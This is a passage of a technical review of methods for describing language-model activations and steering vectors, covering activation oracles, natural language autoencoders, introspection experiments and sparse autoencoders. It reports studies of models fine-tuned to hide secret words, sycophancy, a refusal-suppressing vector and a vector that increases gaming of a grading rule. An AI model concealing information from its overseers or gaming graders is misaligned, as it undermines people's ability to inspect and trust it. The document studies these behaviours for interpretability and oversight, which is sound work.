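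Jakkli and colleagues also tested whether the oracle could detect sycophancy. They collected about 200 prompts on which Qwen switched its answer after a hint about the user's preference, and asked the oracle which responses the hint had influenced. They scored the oracle by AUC, the probability of ranking a random influenced response above a random uninfluenced one, so 0.5 is chance. The oracle's AUC was around 0.55, or 0.60 when it received the whole response. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, which suggests that the oracle missed available information. But Jakkli and colleagues tested the probe on its own training data, so it may have memorized some of the cases.

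Even an oracle's correct answers can mislead. An oracle spends most of its training predicting nearby words, so it may recover the text around an activation and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion. To test for it, they changed the reasoning before a point where Qwen was about to correct itself, but kept the words at that point the same. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but in all 8 it only repeated a keyword from just before that point.

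In a stricter test, the probed activations came from identical words, and only the earlier context differed. In one version Qwen had all the information it needed to solve a problem, and in the other a key fact was missing. The oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. Jakkli and colleagues don't show that those activations carried the fact, so the oracle may have had little to find.

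A steering vector has no surrounding text, so text inversion is less of a concern, but an oracle can still guess from general knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues asked oracles about politically sensitive topics on which Chinese models give false answers, and the answers were as good or better when the oracle received no activations. The oracle started as a copy of Qwen, so it already had the facts that Qwen's answers concealed. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, therefore recommends running any oracle without activations as a standard check.

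### Better training and better scoring

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, made the four changes to oracle training mentioned earlier, partly in response to these complaints. They suspected that training on LatentQA questions led oracles to guess. Many of those questions ask for prompt details that the activations may not contain, and an oracle that has to answer anyway learns to produce something plausible.

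They replaced these questions with new ones about the model's own reasoning. A language model cut a chain of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations from that part. This change alone raised the oracle's chance-adjusted score on AObench, a set of tests they built for the purpose, from 0.244 to 0.310. With activations from five neighboring layers, training text written by the model itself, and a stronger injection, the score reached 0.435. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to only 0.205, so vagueness remained a serious problem.

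Bauer and colleagues also argue that earlier tests underrated the original oracle. On a sycophancy task, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions was 0.50, which is chance, because it nearly always answered "No". But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" was informative, with an AUC of 0.83, so the oracle had extracted information that its answers did not express.

This doesn't fully answer Jakkli and colleagues. Bauer and colleagues attribute the poor sycophancy result to scoring by accuracy, but the post's figure of 0.55 was already an AUC, so something else must explain the difference between 0.55 and 0.83, perhaps the prompts, the size of the model or the number of activations supplied.

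How well a describer does depends heavily on how many activations it reads. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With 50, it outscored Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text. A describer reading a steering vector has only that one vector, so it can't gain anything from neighboring positions.

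Bauer and colleagues tried to reduce invented answers in a secret-word test by sampling ten answers to each question and keeping only the questions where at least eight of the ten answers agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6 percent to 94.3 percent, but only 19.4 percent of the questions remained. Out of 1,000 questions, the filter would leave 194 answers, about 183 of them right. Without it, about 466 answers would be right, but there would be no way to tell which ones.

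Checking for agreement between samples filters out guesses that vary, but not guesses that stay the same. An oracle that answers 10 to every arithmetic problem is perfectly consistent, and so is a steered model that keeps naming "apple". Researchers would also have to check that the answer changes when the steering vector does.

### Whose knowledge the description contains

A describer is a language model with plenty of knowledge, so its successes are hard to interpret. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether descriptions contain privileged information, which they define as information someone can get by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model.

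Li and colleagues began with questions that earlier studies had used to show that describers work, such as which currency a country uses. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a LatentQA describer with access to the activations averaged 0.64. The same model also scored 0.64 when it read the input text and answered the question, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. For Ministral-8B-Instruct, reading the text scored 0.68 and LatentQA scored 0.61. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activations, and answers based on the reconstruction were about as good as LatentQA's on most of the tasks. So a describer could do well on these questions just by recovering the input text from the activations and using general knowledge.

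Li and colleagues designed a test that a describer couldn't pass using general knowledge. They invented people and fine-tuned the target model, but not the describer, on their biographies. In one version, each person's attributes fitted the stereotypes attached to the name, and LatentQA named the right country 72 percent of the time. That fell to 3 percent when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. The describer's answers then matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned. With made-up names and made-up attributes, LatentQA and Patchscopes both scored zero on every question.

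They then reversed the roles, so that the describer had learned the made-up facts and the target had not. A faithful describer would have scored zero, because the activations couldn't contain facts that the target had never learned. LatentQA scored between 12 and 45 percent, depending on the attribute. The made-up answers came from a small set, so some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but the describer could only have got the answers from its own training.

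Oracles can go somewhat beyond what they already know. Karvonen and colleagues also used shuffled attributes, and their oracles improved with training even though they had never learned about the fictional people. But a fluent, plausible description of a steering vector may still come more from the describer's own knowledge than from the vector. If a vector was made from pirate stories and the describer mentions ships, it may have read "ships" from the vector, or it may have read only "pirates" and inferred the ships.

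Using a copy of the target model as the describer makes this harder to determine, because the two share most of their knowledge. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its experiments, where the describer and the monitored model start from the same base model. An unrelated describer would be easier to check, but it may be unable to read the activations. When Li and colleagues had Ministral describe Llama's activations, LatentQA's accuracy on the currency questions fell from 79 percent to zero.

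Zhao and colleagues got around this by training an adapter that translates one model's activations into inputs for another. The much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 0.624 on Llama-3.1-8B's activations, slightly better than the 0.608 that a copy of Llama achieved. On Mistral-Small-24B's activations, Qwen scored 0.638 and a copy of Mistral scored 0.587. However, Karvonen and colleagues cite work in which Belinda Li and others trained models to explain their own computations, such as what a sparse-autoencoder feature represents. Those models explained their own internals better than other models could. A describer may therefore do better when it comes from the same model as the activations, but it can also read activations from a different model.

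### Oracles that share the subject's blind spot

A describer built from the model under study can also miss traits that it shares with that model. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues studied versions of OLMo-2-1B with one of two unusual traits, a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. They trained one oracle on a model with each trait. The Italian-food oracle detected the submarine trait about as well as an ordinary oracle did, but it often missed the preference for Italian food. The submarine oracle had the opposite problem. Oracles for Gemma-2-9B models with secret words showed a similar weakness.

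Fornasiere and colleagues propose an explanation in which each activation from a model with a trait is roughly the sum of a part that depends on the prompt and a part that reflects the trait. The correct answers in oracle training concern the prompt, and the trait is present throughout, so mentioning the trait never helps. The oracle therefore learns to disregard the trait, and continues to do so even when a researcher wants to know about it.

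Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, looked inside oracles with this problem. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at one of five secret words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book") and trained oracles on the resulting models. For the models trained only on this hinting game, an oracle built from the original Qwen named the secret word 94 percent of the time. The rate was 71 percent for oracles built from models with a different secret word, and only 35 percent for oracles built from models with the same secret word.

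The failing oracles had not lost the information. A probe on their late-layer activations could still identify the secret word far more often than chance, even though the word ranked poorly in the oracles' own output. A probe can succeed by detecting which fine-tuned model an activation came from, as Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge for their probes on the secret-keeping models, so this result needs some caution. But when they removed the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 alone, the probability of the right word rose, which is good evidence that the fine-tuning in those layers was keeping the word out of the answer.

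When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the leaf oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the moon oracle did the reverse. The failing oracles were often confident in their wrong answers, so low confidence would not have been a warning.

Neither study tested steering vectors. If Fornasiere and colleagues are right about the cause, though, an oracle is most likely to fail on traits that the model nearly always shows. When an oracle is trained on a polite chat model, almost every example contains politeness, but few of the training questions are about it. The oracle might then have trouble describing a vector for politeness, even though "politeness" is a common word that it can use in other contexts.

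### Describing sums and differences

Most of these experiments used whole activations, but a steering vector is usually a difference between activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether describers trained only on whole activations can also describe combinations of them. They used natural language autoencoders for four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

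Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tried analogies. Taking the activation for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" should give something close to "queen". Across 30,176 such combinations, the descriptions named the target word 80 to 87 percent of the time when the activations came from the words themselves, and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Because the describers could have produced "queen" from "woman" alone, the researchers looked separately at analogies in which the third word alone never led to the target. The descriptions still named the target 77 to 82 percent of the time.

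An analogy is an easier test than a steering vector. It adds two activations and subtracts one, so whatever all activations have in common remains, and the result still resembles an ordinary activation. A plain difference cancels the common part. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested plain differences, by subtracting a model's activations from those of a version fine-tuned to hide a secret word. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the fine-tuned models. Training the describer further on such differences improved the results for models left out of that training.

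The targets were again secret words, so the results may not carry over to a vector for a style or an attitude, which doesn't correspond to a single word. The results do show that a describer can read some difference vectors without having trained on any, and that training on them makes it better at this.

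## Activations outside the model's normal range

A description can also fail because the activations involved are unlike those the model normally processes. If a steered model describes its own vector, strong steering may impair its ability to write an answer. Using a separate model to describe the vector avoids this problem, but the vector may be an unfamiliar kind of input, since most models that describe activations are trained on whole activations.

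Weaker steering may fix a garbled self-report, but it doesn't help a describer that receives only the vector, because the vector's direction is the same at every strength.

### How far steering moves an activation

Suppose the steering vector is at right angles to the activation. This is a fair approximation for unrelated directions, since the cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically only about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Adding the vector at relative strength r turns the activation by an angle θ and multiplies its length by a factor that also depends only on r:

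tan θ = r

length factor = √(1 + r²)

| r | Turn | New length | Original part after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 1.005 times | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 27° | 1.12 times | 89% |
| 1 | 45° | 1.41 times | 71% |
| 3 | 72° | 3.16 times | 32% |

The activation is 0.5 percent longer at r = 0.1, 41 percent longer at r = 1, and roughly three times as long at r = 3.

The last column matters because each layer in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models rescales an activation to a standard length before processing it. Rescaling removes the extra length but also shrinks the original activation to 1/√(1 + r²) of its usual size. At r = 3, the model's information about the text enters the next layer at about a third of its normal size, alongside a steering component three times as large. This may be why strongly steered models lose track of the question.

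The angle the activation turns and its change in length are different if the vector is not at right angles to it. For example, if the cosine between them is −0.5 and r = 1, the activation turns 60° but its length stays the same, so an activation of normal length can still be outside the model's normal range.

Rotating an activation by a large angle doesn't necessarily make it abnormal, because two ordinary texts can produce activations that are 45° apart. A better test is whether any text produces activations like the steered ones. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) introduces a search for a string of tokens that, when added to a prompt, brings the activations close to their steered values. For a vector that makes a model answer in German, the string reproduced the steered behavior almost perfectly and transferred well to other prompts and models. The string for a vector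 that suppresses refusals passed a test that looked for stock refusal phrases but only partly passed a stricter one. Mishra and colleagues proved that a prompt almost surely can't match steered activations exactly, but the German example shows that it can get close enough to reproduce the behavior. How abnormal a steered activation is seems to depend on the concept as well as the steering strength.

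### A pirate vector at three strengths

A small experiment in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* shows how a description can change with steering strength. The researchers steered a Qwen3 model with a pirate vector at coefficients from 0 to 1. At each coefficient, they asked an activation oracle five questions about the steered activations, such as what the model was thinking about.

At a steering strength of 0.15, Qwen answered a question about its day almost exactly as it did without steering, and a language model that read the text found no change. Yet the oracle described Qwen as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea and the wonders of the ocean". At 0.5, Qwen greeted the user with "Ahoy, matey" and talked about grog. At 1.0, Qwen wrote a long string of 4s, and the oracle returned empty answers.

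The result at 0.15 suggests that an oracle can detect a vector's content at strengths too low to damage the model. But the result comes from only one vector, and the post quotes just three of the oracle's answers at that strength and none from the unsteered model. Without r, the coefficients are also hard to compare with those in other experiments.

The empty answers at 1.0 have two possible causes. Qwen may have been so damaged that its activations no longer contained any information about pirates, or the activations may still have contained it in a form that the oracle couldn't decode. Giving the oracle the pirate vector alone would help distinguish these, because the vector doesn't change with the damage to Qwen.

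Steering can also make a model return empty responses. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-32B did this at certain combinations of strength and layer when it was steered toward treating a prompt as a test. A model that returns nothing when asked about its vector at such a setting would probably return nothing for other questions too. Asking it an unrelated question at the same strength would show whether it can still answer at all.

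### Asking models about injected concepts

Lindsey's concept-injection experiments tested self-reports at different strengths. For each of 50 randomly selected words, he made a vector by recording a Claude model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about" that word, then subtracting the average activation for other words. Claude Opus 4.1's self-reports were best at strengths 2 and 4, with the vector added about two-thirds of the way through the model.

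At higher strengths, the concept dominated the answer. With "dust", Opus claimed to see a faint speck of dust, and with "vegetables" it answered that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Lindsey calls this "brain damage". A human reader can identify the concept from these answers, but they fail as descriptions because Opus is talking about the concept instead of reporting on its own state.

Two studies from 2026 repeated the experiment with open models. Lederman and Mahowald used Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts. In the table, "detected" means the model reported an injected thought, and a false alarm is such a report when nothing was injected.

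| Model | Strength | Detected | Named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | at least 20% | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.5 to 6 | 53.9% (layer 30) | 13.9% (layer 70) | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 to 10 | 31.7% (layer 30) | 12.9% (layer 30) | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4 (layer 37 of 62) | 38.2% | about 18–25% | 0% |

The Gemma study reports its naming rate as a share of detections. The rate rose from 46.9 percent for concepts that Gemma rarely detected to 66.1 percent for those it almost always detected, which works out to 18 to 25 percent of all trials. The strengths in the table are values of α, so they aren't comparable across models.

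No model named the concept in much more than a quarter of trials, even though every target was an ordinary word. The rates for Qwen and Llama also leave out trials with garbled answers, because Lederman and Mahowald counted only coherent ones. Qwen's best naming rate, 13.9 percent, came from layer 70, where coherence dropped sharply. If half the answers there were garbled, for example, Qwen would have named the concept in only about 7 percent of all trials. Excluding garbled answers makes sense when testing whether a model can introspect, but for someone who wants a description, a garbled answer is also a failure.

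### Failures that damage can't explain

Many of the failures were fluent, sensible answers. When Qwen reports an injected thought about an apple, it can still understand the question and write a sentence despite the steering.

Gemma's detection rate depended heavily on the concept. At the same layer and strength, Gemma detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90 percent of the time and never detected 63 of them. It always detected "garlic" and never "silk", and the study ruled out vector length as the explanation. With "silk", Gemma's responses were clear English denials of any injection and showed no sign of the concept.

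*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also found two ways to improve Gemma's reports without weakening the injection. The first was to remove the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests, on the theory that post-training had taught Gemma to deny having thoughts. At strength 2, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and correct naming from 4.6 to 24.1 percent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 percent. The second was to train a vector that is always added at one layer. On 100 concepts held out of training, this raised the rate of detecting and naming the concept by 54.7 percentage points, with no false alarms.

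The injected vectors were as abnormal as before, yet Gemma could now name many more of them. So most of those failures must have happened because Gemma was bad at describing the vectors or reluctant to report them, not because of damage. The same study cites fine-tuning by Rivera and Africa, after which a model correctly named 71.2 percent of new concepts.

It also cites an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues that avoids damage during the answer. They steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it read the first turn of a conversation, then asked it about the injection with steering switched off. Qwen detected 0.3 percent of the injections, but the rate rose to almost 40 percent when the prompt included accurate information about how models can introspect. Damage therefore did not cause the low initial rate, since changing the prompt was enough to raise it.

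However, when Lederman and Mahowald switched off steering while Qwen3-235B answered, the model still detected the injection about as often but mentioned the injected concept far less. They conclude that Qwen can detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and that it often names the concept only because steering makes the word more likely as it writes. If so, the steering that garbles some answers also produces the right word in others, and a researcher who weakens it to get cleaner answers may get fewer correct ones.

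### Yes-bias and random directions

A model that reports an injected thought may not be responding to the vector's content. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) measured how far injection shifted Llama-3.1-8B toward answering "Yes" when asked whether it detected a thought. Injection shifted the model just as far toward "Yes" on other questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The correlation between the two shifts was 0.999 across eight layers and five strengths.

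Larger models do better on this control. Lindsey found that injection did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, and Lederman and Mahowald found little general yes-bias in their models. But Qwen gave some absurd answers when a question resembled the one about injected thoughts. At layer 30 and strength 6, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 percent of trials, and it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3 percent of its coherent answers. Both rates are lower than Qwen's rate for the real question, so some of its detections are probably genuine. But a "yes" from a small model is almost no evidence that it has read the vector.

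Another possibility is that models notice only that an activation is abnormal. Zou, Sun and colleagues tested this in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026). They listed ten tokens in a prompt and added a vector at one of them. The model had to say which token they had changed, or answer "none". They set the vector's strength relative to the activation's length, which is the same quantity as r. The best values were 3 for Qwen3-4B, 6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 5 for Gemma-3-12B. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation, adding it at these strengths turns the activation by 72° to 81°.

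With the tokens numbered in order, the three models located concept vectors 48, 72 and 84 percent of the time. They located random directions of the same length 0.8, 6.7 and 0 percent of the time, and reported a change about as rarely as when there was none. The random directions made the activations just as long, so unusual length alone can't explain the models' success with concept vectors.

The comparison exaggerates the difference between concept vectors and random ones. From a large vocabulary, Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials, but they didn't select the random directions this way. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 could occasionally detect a random vector, but only when its length matched that of a concept vector at strength 8, which is far above the strengths that worked best for concepts.

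Zou and colleagues' results also show that an extreme activation doesn't always prevent a correct answer. At r = 6 the added vector is six times as long as the activation, but they added it at only one token of the prompt. Most steering changes the activation at every token of the answer, so the same r can do far more damage.

### Matching the length of a vector

A separate describer can receive the vector while its own activations stay mostly normal. If h is an activation oracle's own activation at a placeholder token and v is the vector, Karvonen and colleagues insert it as

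h' = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Norm-matched injection keeps only the direction of v, so an oracle can accept activations, differences between activations and sparse-autoencoder features without a separate adjustment for each. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector to h because replacing h made activations grow too large during training.

In effect, the formula steers the oracle at r = 1, whatever the vector's original length. Vectors of length 2 and 200 that point the same way therefore give the oracle identical inputs, and its answers can't show which has the larger effect on the steered model. The formula also scales a tiny difference that is mostly noise up to full size. The oracle in the pirate experiment used this kind of injection, so the length of Qwen's activations can't explain the oracle's empty answers at coefficient 1.0.

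When Bauer and colleagues doubled the injection strength (r = 2), overall performance improved only slightly, but the score for avoiding invented details rose from 79 to 85 percent. They suspect that language models tend to spread their attention fairly evenly over tokens, so a single placeholder needs extra weight to determine an answer. Some failures of an oracle may therefore come from a poor choice of injection strength.

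Norm matching gives a steering vector a normal length but doesn't correct its unusual direction. Suppose every ordinary activation is the sum of a shared part of length 40, which is the same for all texts, and a part of length 30 that depends on the text. If these parts are at right angles, the activation has length 50. Two activations from unrelated texts then have a cosine of 40²/50², or 0.64. Subtracting one from the other removes the shared part, so the steering vector has a cosine of about zero with the activation from any third, unrelated text. Stretching the vector to length 50 doesn't change its direction, so the describer would still receive an input without the shared part, which was present in every activation it trained on.

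### Steering vectors in sparse autoencoders

The missing shared part causes clear errors in sparse autoencoders. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, examined a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. They made it from 340 pairs of prompts. An autoencoder turns an activation a into a list of feature scores:

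f(a) = σ(Wa + b)

W and b are learned, and σ turns negative scores into zeros. The names of the highest-scoring features can then serve as a description.

The corrigibility vector was much shorter than an ordinary activation, so Wv was small and the fixed term b dominated the scores. Mayne and colleagues showed this by giving the autoencoder a vector of zeros, which has no content to describe. Four of its five highest-scoring features were the same as for the corrigibility vector, and the top feature scored 89.06 for the zeros and 95.04 for corrigibility. The corrigibility vector's top features therefore mostly reflected b.

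Scaling the vector to a normal length didn't solve the problem. Ordinary activations are strongly negative on average in the direction of the top feature, number 4888. The autoencoder learned a bias of 86.2 for this feature to offset that average, so the feature's score is normally near zero. The subtraction used to make the steering vector removed the negative part that the activations share, so the bias had nothing to cancel. The feature therefore appears highly active even though the vector has little to do with it.

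The autoencoder also can't represent which features a steering vector weakens. Of the features that were active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2 percent were stronger on the negative set. The autoencoder gives a weakened feature a value of zero, so the feature looks irrelevant. Weakening one feature can also make another appear active. Feature 14004 was strong on the negative prompts, so the vector points away from it. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either set, but it received a high score because it points almost the opposite way from 14004, with a cosine of −0.82.

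Mayne and colleagues suggest running the autoencoder on the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting the feature scores. Each input is then an ordinary activation, and the result can contain negative numbers, but every difference includes the errors from two decompositions. They left testing this for future work. They also discuss methods that keep the autoencoder's features but calculate the scores differently. These methods avoid the unfamiliar input, but they still need a way to handle negative scores and features that point in nearly opposite directions.

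Language-model describers have no rule that turns negative values into zeros, so these results don't directly apply to them. But they are trained mostly to describe what an activation contains, and may have little training in describing what a vector removes. When Lindsey reversed his concept vectors, Opus 4.1 detected them about as often as the originals, but the words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", showed no pattern. He had made each vector by subtracting an average over many words, so it isn't clear what the correct description of a reversed vector would have been. A vector that makes a model hedge less would be a better test, because the reduction has an obvious description.

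### Natural language autoencoders and steering

Natural language autoencoders also train on whole activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) take activations from a middle-to-late layer as a model processes ordinary text. They scale each activation to length 1, multiply it by a fixed constant and insert it in place of a token's embedding. As with norm-matched injection, the describer receives no information about the vector's original length.

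The describer started as a copy of the model under study. Before further training, its explanations were nonsense because it had never been given a mid-layer activation in place of a token embedding. The researchers fixed this by first training it on summaries of the text that produced each activation. Unfamiliar input can therefore ruin a description even when the describer is as capable as the model it describes.

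The closest test with steering is in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). It used vectors for 58 concepts adapted from Lindsey's, each made from 64 pairs of passages. The researchers added a vector at layer 12 of a Qwen model, at every position of 48 web documents. The added vector was usually as long as the median activation, so r was about 1. They then ran the rest of the model, had the autoencoder describe the resulting activations, and asked a judge whether the concept appeared in the description. They excluded the xylophone vector because it didn't make Qwen talk about xylophones, which was sensible because a description shouldn't be marked wrong for omitting an effect the vector didn't have.

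This measures how well an autoencoder describes steered activations, as in the pirate experiment. These activations still contain the shared part that a bare steering vector lacks. The experiments by Blasi Núñez and colleagues with plain differences are closer to describing a bare vector. Their success suggests that an unfamiliar direction is less of an obstacle for these describers than for sparse autoencoders.

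To make a steering vector from descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generate whole activations and subtract one from the other, instead of generating a bare difference. They took a description of Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit" and edited it to be about a mouse. They then converted both versions into activations and steered Opus with the difference, which changed the rhyme about half the time. A researcher who still has the examples behind a steering vector could describe it in a similar way, by having the describer read the average activations for the positive and negative examples separately and then comparing the two descriptions.

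### Descriptions at a different strength

Lowering the strength keeps activations closer to the model's normal range. But a vector may produce its behavior only when it is strong, so a description obtained at low strength might concern a different effect. The pirate experiment gives some reason to worry about this. At a strength of 0.15, the oracle mentioned the sea, adventure and mischief, while at 0.5 Qwen spoke in pirate dialect. An instruction to think about the ocean would probably not make a model speak that way.

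A model's response also needn't grow in proportion to steering strength. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* identified features in Gemma that promote the answer "No" when someone asks about an injected thought. Many of these features are most active without steering and weaken as the strength increases in either direction, so a vector and its opposite can have the same effect on them. An effect invisible at one strength can also appear suddenly at another.

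The objection is right that a description of a vector at one strength doesn't automatically apply at another. A description should therefore target the vector at a particular strength, and plug-in evaluation can use the same pair. Suppose a description from coefficient 0.15 closes 80 percent of the gap in how often the model mentions the sea at that strength, but only 10 percent of the gap in pirate dialect at 0.5. Then it describes the weak effect well and the strong effect poorly. If it instead closes most of both gaps, the objection fails for that vector.

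Norm matching discards the vector's strength, so an oracle that receives the bare vector can at best describe what the direction tends to do. To capture the behavior at a particular strength, it is better to train a new word on text that the model wrote at that strength, provided the text is still coherent.

For some vectors, no strength gives both coherent text and the intended behavior. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an attempt to make Gemma 3 models say that a caracara, which is a falcon, is an owl. The vector was the activation for "owl" minus the activation for "hawk". Smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still do simple coding tasks, but the larger ones became incoherent before they ever called the bird an owl. The experiment used only a basic form of steering on a few factual questions, and false facts may be unusually hard to steer toward. But in those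 larger models the vector produced no owl behavior, so the description "owls" would have matched the vector's label but not its effect.

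## One vector with several effects

A description can also fail because the vector has more than one effect. The model may describe one effect well and miss another, even if it is good at interpreting vectors and the steering is mild.

### The arithmetic of a mixed vector

A mixed vector is a weighted sum:

v = Σ aᵢfᵢ

Each fᵢ is a direction of length 1 with its own effect on what the model writes, and aᵢ is its weight. The vector counts as mixed if a researcher could produce at least two of these effects separately.

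Suppose v = 0.8f₁ + 0.6f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are unit vectors at right angles, so v has length 1. The cosine between f₁ and v is 0.8, which is very high in a space with thousands of dimensions, and f₁ covers 0.8², or 64 percent, of v's squared length. But a description that captures f₁ perfectly and leaves out f₂ still misses an entire effect, with three-quarters the weight of the one it includes.

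A description that covers 64 percent of the squared length may cover a different share of the behavior. If the model reacts strongly to f₂ and barely to f₁, even a perfect description of f₁ could close almost none of the gap.

Directions for related traits often overlap, which makes partial descriptions look better than they are. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" have a correlation of 0.601, and steering with the "nervous" vector also affects carelessness, though less than it affects nervousness. If f₁ and f₂ had a cosine of 0.6, the same weights would give v a cosine of 0.92 with f₁ and 0.86 with f₂, so a description of either direction alone would seem nearly complete.

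### How the examples mix a vector

The weights come from the examples. If each activation is a sum of features, subtracting the averages gives

aᵢ = average amount of fᵢ in the positive examples − average amount in the negative examples

The weight is zero only if fᵢ is equally common in both sets. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, vocabulary, answer format and task framing among the things that often differ.

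*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports a controlled test with ten AxBench concepts, comparing a dataset with a natural mix of topics to one in which about 90 percent of the examples came from a single group of topics. On the skewed data, a close relative of the difference-in-means vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so topic made up about 72 percent of its squared length. Its steering score fell from 0.565 on the natural mix to 0.306 on the skewed data. Removing the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, so the skewed vector still contained the concept. A describer that named only the topic would have been marked wrong against the concept label, even though topic made up most of the vector.

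In some cases, a vector's main effect is an unintended one. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors meant to improve a model's judgments about whether one statement follows from another. When the model's errors are concentrated on one answer, contrasting its successes with its failures is nearly the same as contrasting the two answers, so the resulting vector may simply push the model toward one of them. "Answers 'entailment' more often" would then accurately describe a vector labeled as improving reasoning.

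Crossing the two differences shows what each contributes. The post *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* describes a vector for Qwen3.6-27B made from two kinds of prompt. One told the model that a script would check whether its answer matched the correct one, and the other that a person would rate how good the answer was. A commenter pointed out that these differ both in who grades the answer and in what earns a good grade. The commenter therefore wrote prompts for all four combinations of machine or human (M or H) and correctness or quality (C or Q), and computed

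grader part = [(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)] / 2

criterion part = [(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)] / 2

The two parts add up to MC − HQ, the contrast in the post. Their cosine similarities with the post's vector were 0.661 and 0.757, so neither part alone accounts for the vector.

The commenter then removed the overlap between the parts and steered with each one. The grader part had almost as large an effect as the whole vector on how much the model gamed a stated grading rule, while the criterion part had a much smaller effect. The parts had opposite effects on Machiavellianism. The model scored 34 out of 100 both unsteered and with the whole vector at strength 0.3, but the grader part raised the score to 44 and the criterion part lowered it to 27. A description of the whole vector could therefore leave out Machiavellianism and still be correct, although both parts seem to affect it. These were quick tests,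 and a random vector also lowered the score, to 31, so some of the drop to 27 may be noise.

### Evil, sycophancy and hallucination vectors

The "evil" vector for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may also be a mixture. Its trained word came out as dread, but the model's answers when prompted to be dreadful and not evil scored only 18.71 out of 100 for evil, compared with 92.89 for steered answers and 80.21 for answers written with the trained word.

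The experimenters turned to a trained word because the steered model's replies about its own state were somewhat incoherent. They asked about the word in many ways, and the judge model condensed the replies into a single instruction.

To compare texts with the vector, the experimenters had unsteered Qwen read each answer and computed

projection = a · v / ‖v‖

where a is the average activation on the answer. The projection measures how far a extends in the direction of v. Steered answers had much higher projections than normal ones, and answers written with the trained word were higher still, by more than two standard deviations. The dreadful answers, one of which called the pursuit of power "a grim mirage", projected about as far as the steered ones.

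The sycophancy vector gave a similar but weaker result. Its trained word came out as warmth, and Qwen's synonyms for it included "crush", "smitten" and "head-over-heels". When the experimenters asked for warm but not sycophantic answers, the projections stayed high while the sycophancy score fell from 89.13 to 55.37. That is still fairly high, so either Qwen had trouble being warm without being sycophantic, or the judge had trouble telling the two apart.

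The word for the hallucination vector was "mysticism", but prompting for mystical answers did not lower the hallucination score much. Qwen tended to correct a false claim and then play along with it, which the judge counted as hallucination. The judge's definition of the behavior can therefore affect whether a description looks wrong.

### Wrong description or wrong label?

The description may be wrong, in which case the vector represents evil, as the high evil scores suggest, and the trained word captured only the gloomy style of the steered answers. The experimenters instead think that the label is wrong and that the vector mainly represents dread, which fits the projections of the answers that express dread.

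A mixed vector would explain both sets of results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that v = 0.8f₁ + 0.6f₂, where f₁ is dread and f₂ is evil. A text with 10 units of dread and no evil has a projection of 8, and one with 10 units of evil and no dread has a projection of 6. Both texts lie far along the vector, the dreadful one slightly farther, which is the pattern the experimenters found when they also prompted for "evil but not dreadful". "Evil" and "dread" would then each be a true but incomplete description of the vector.

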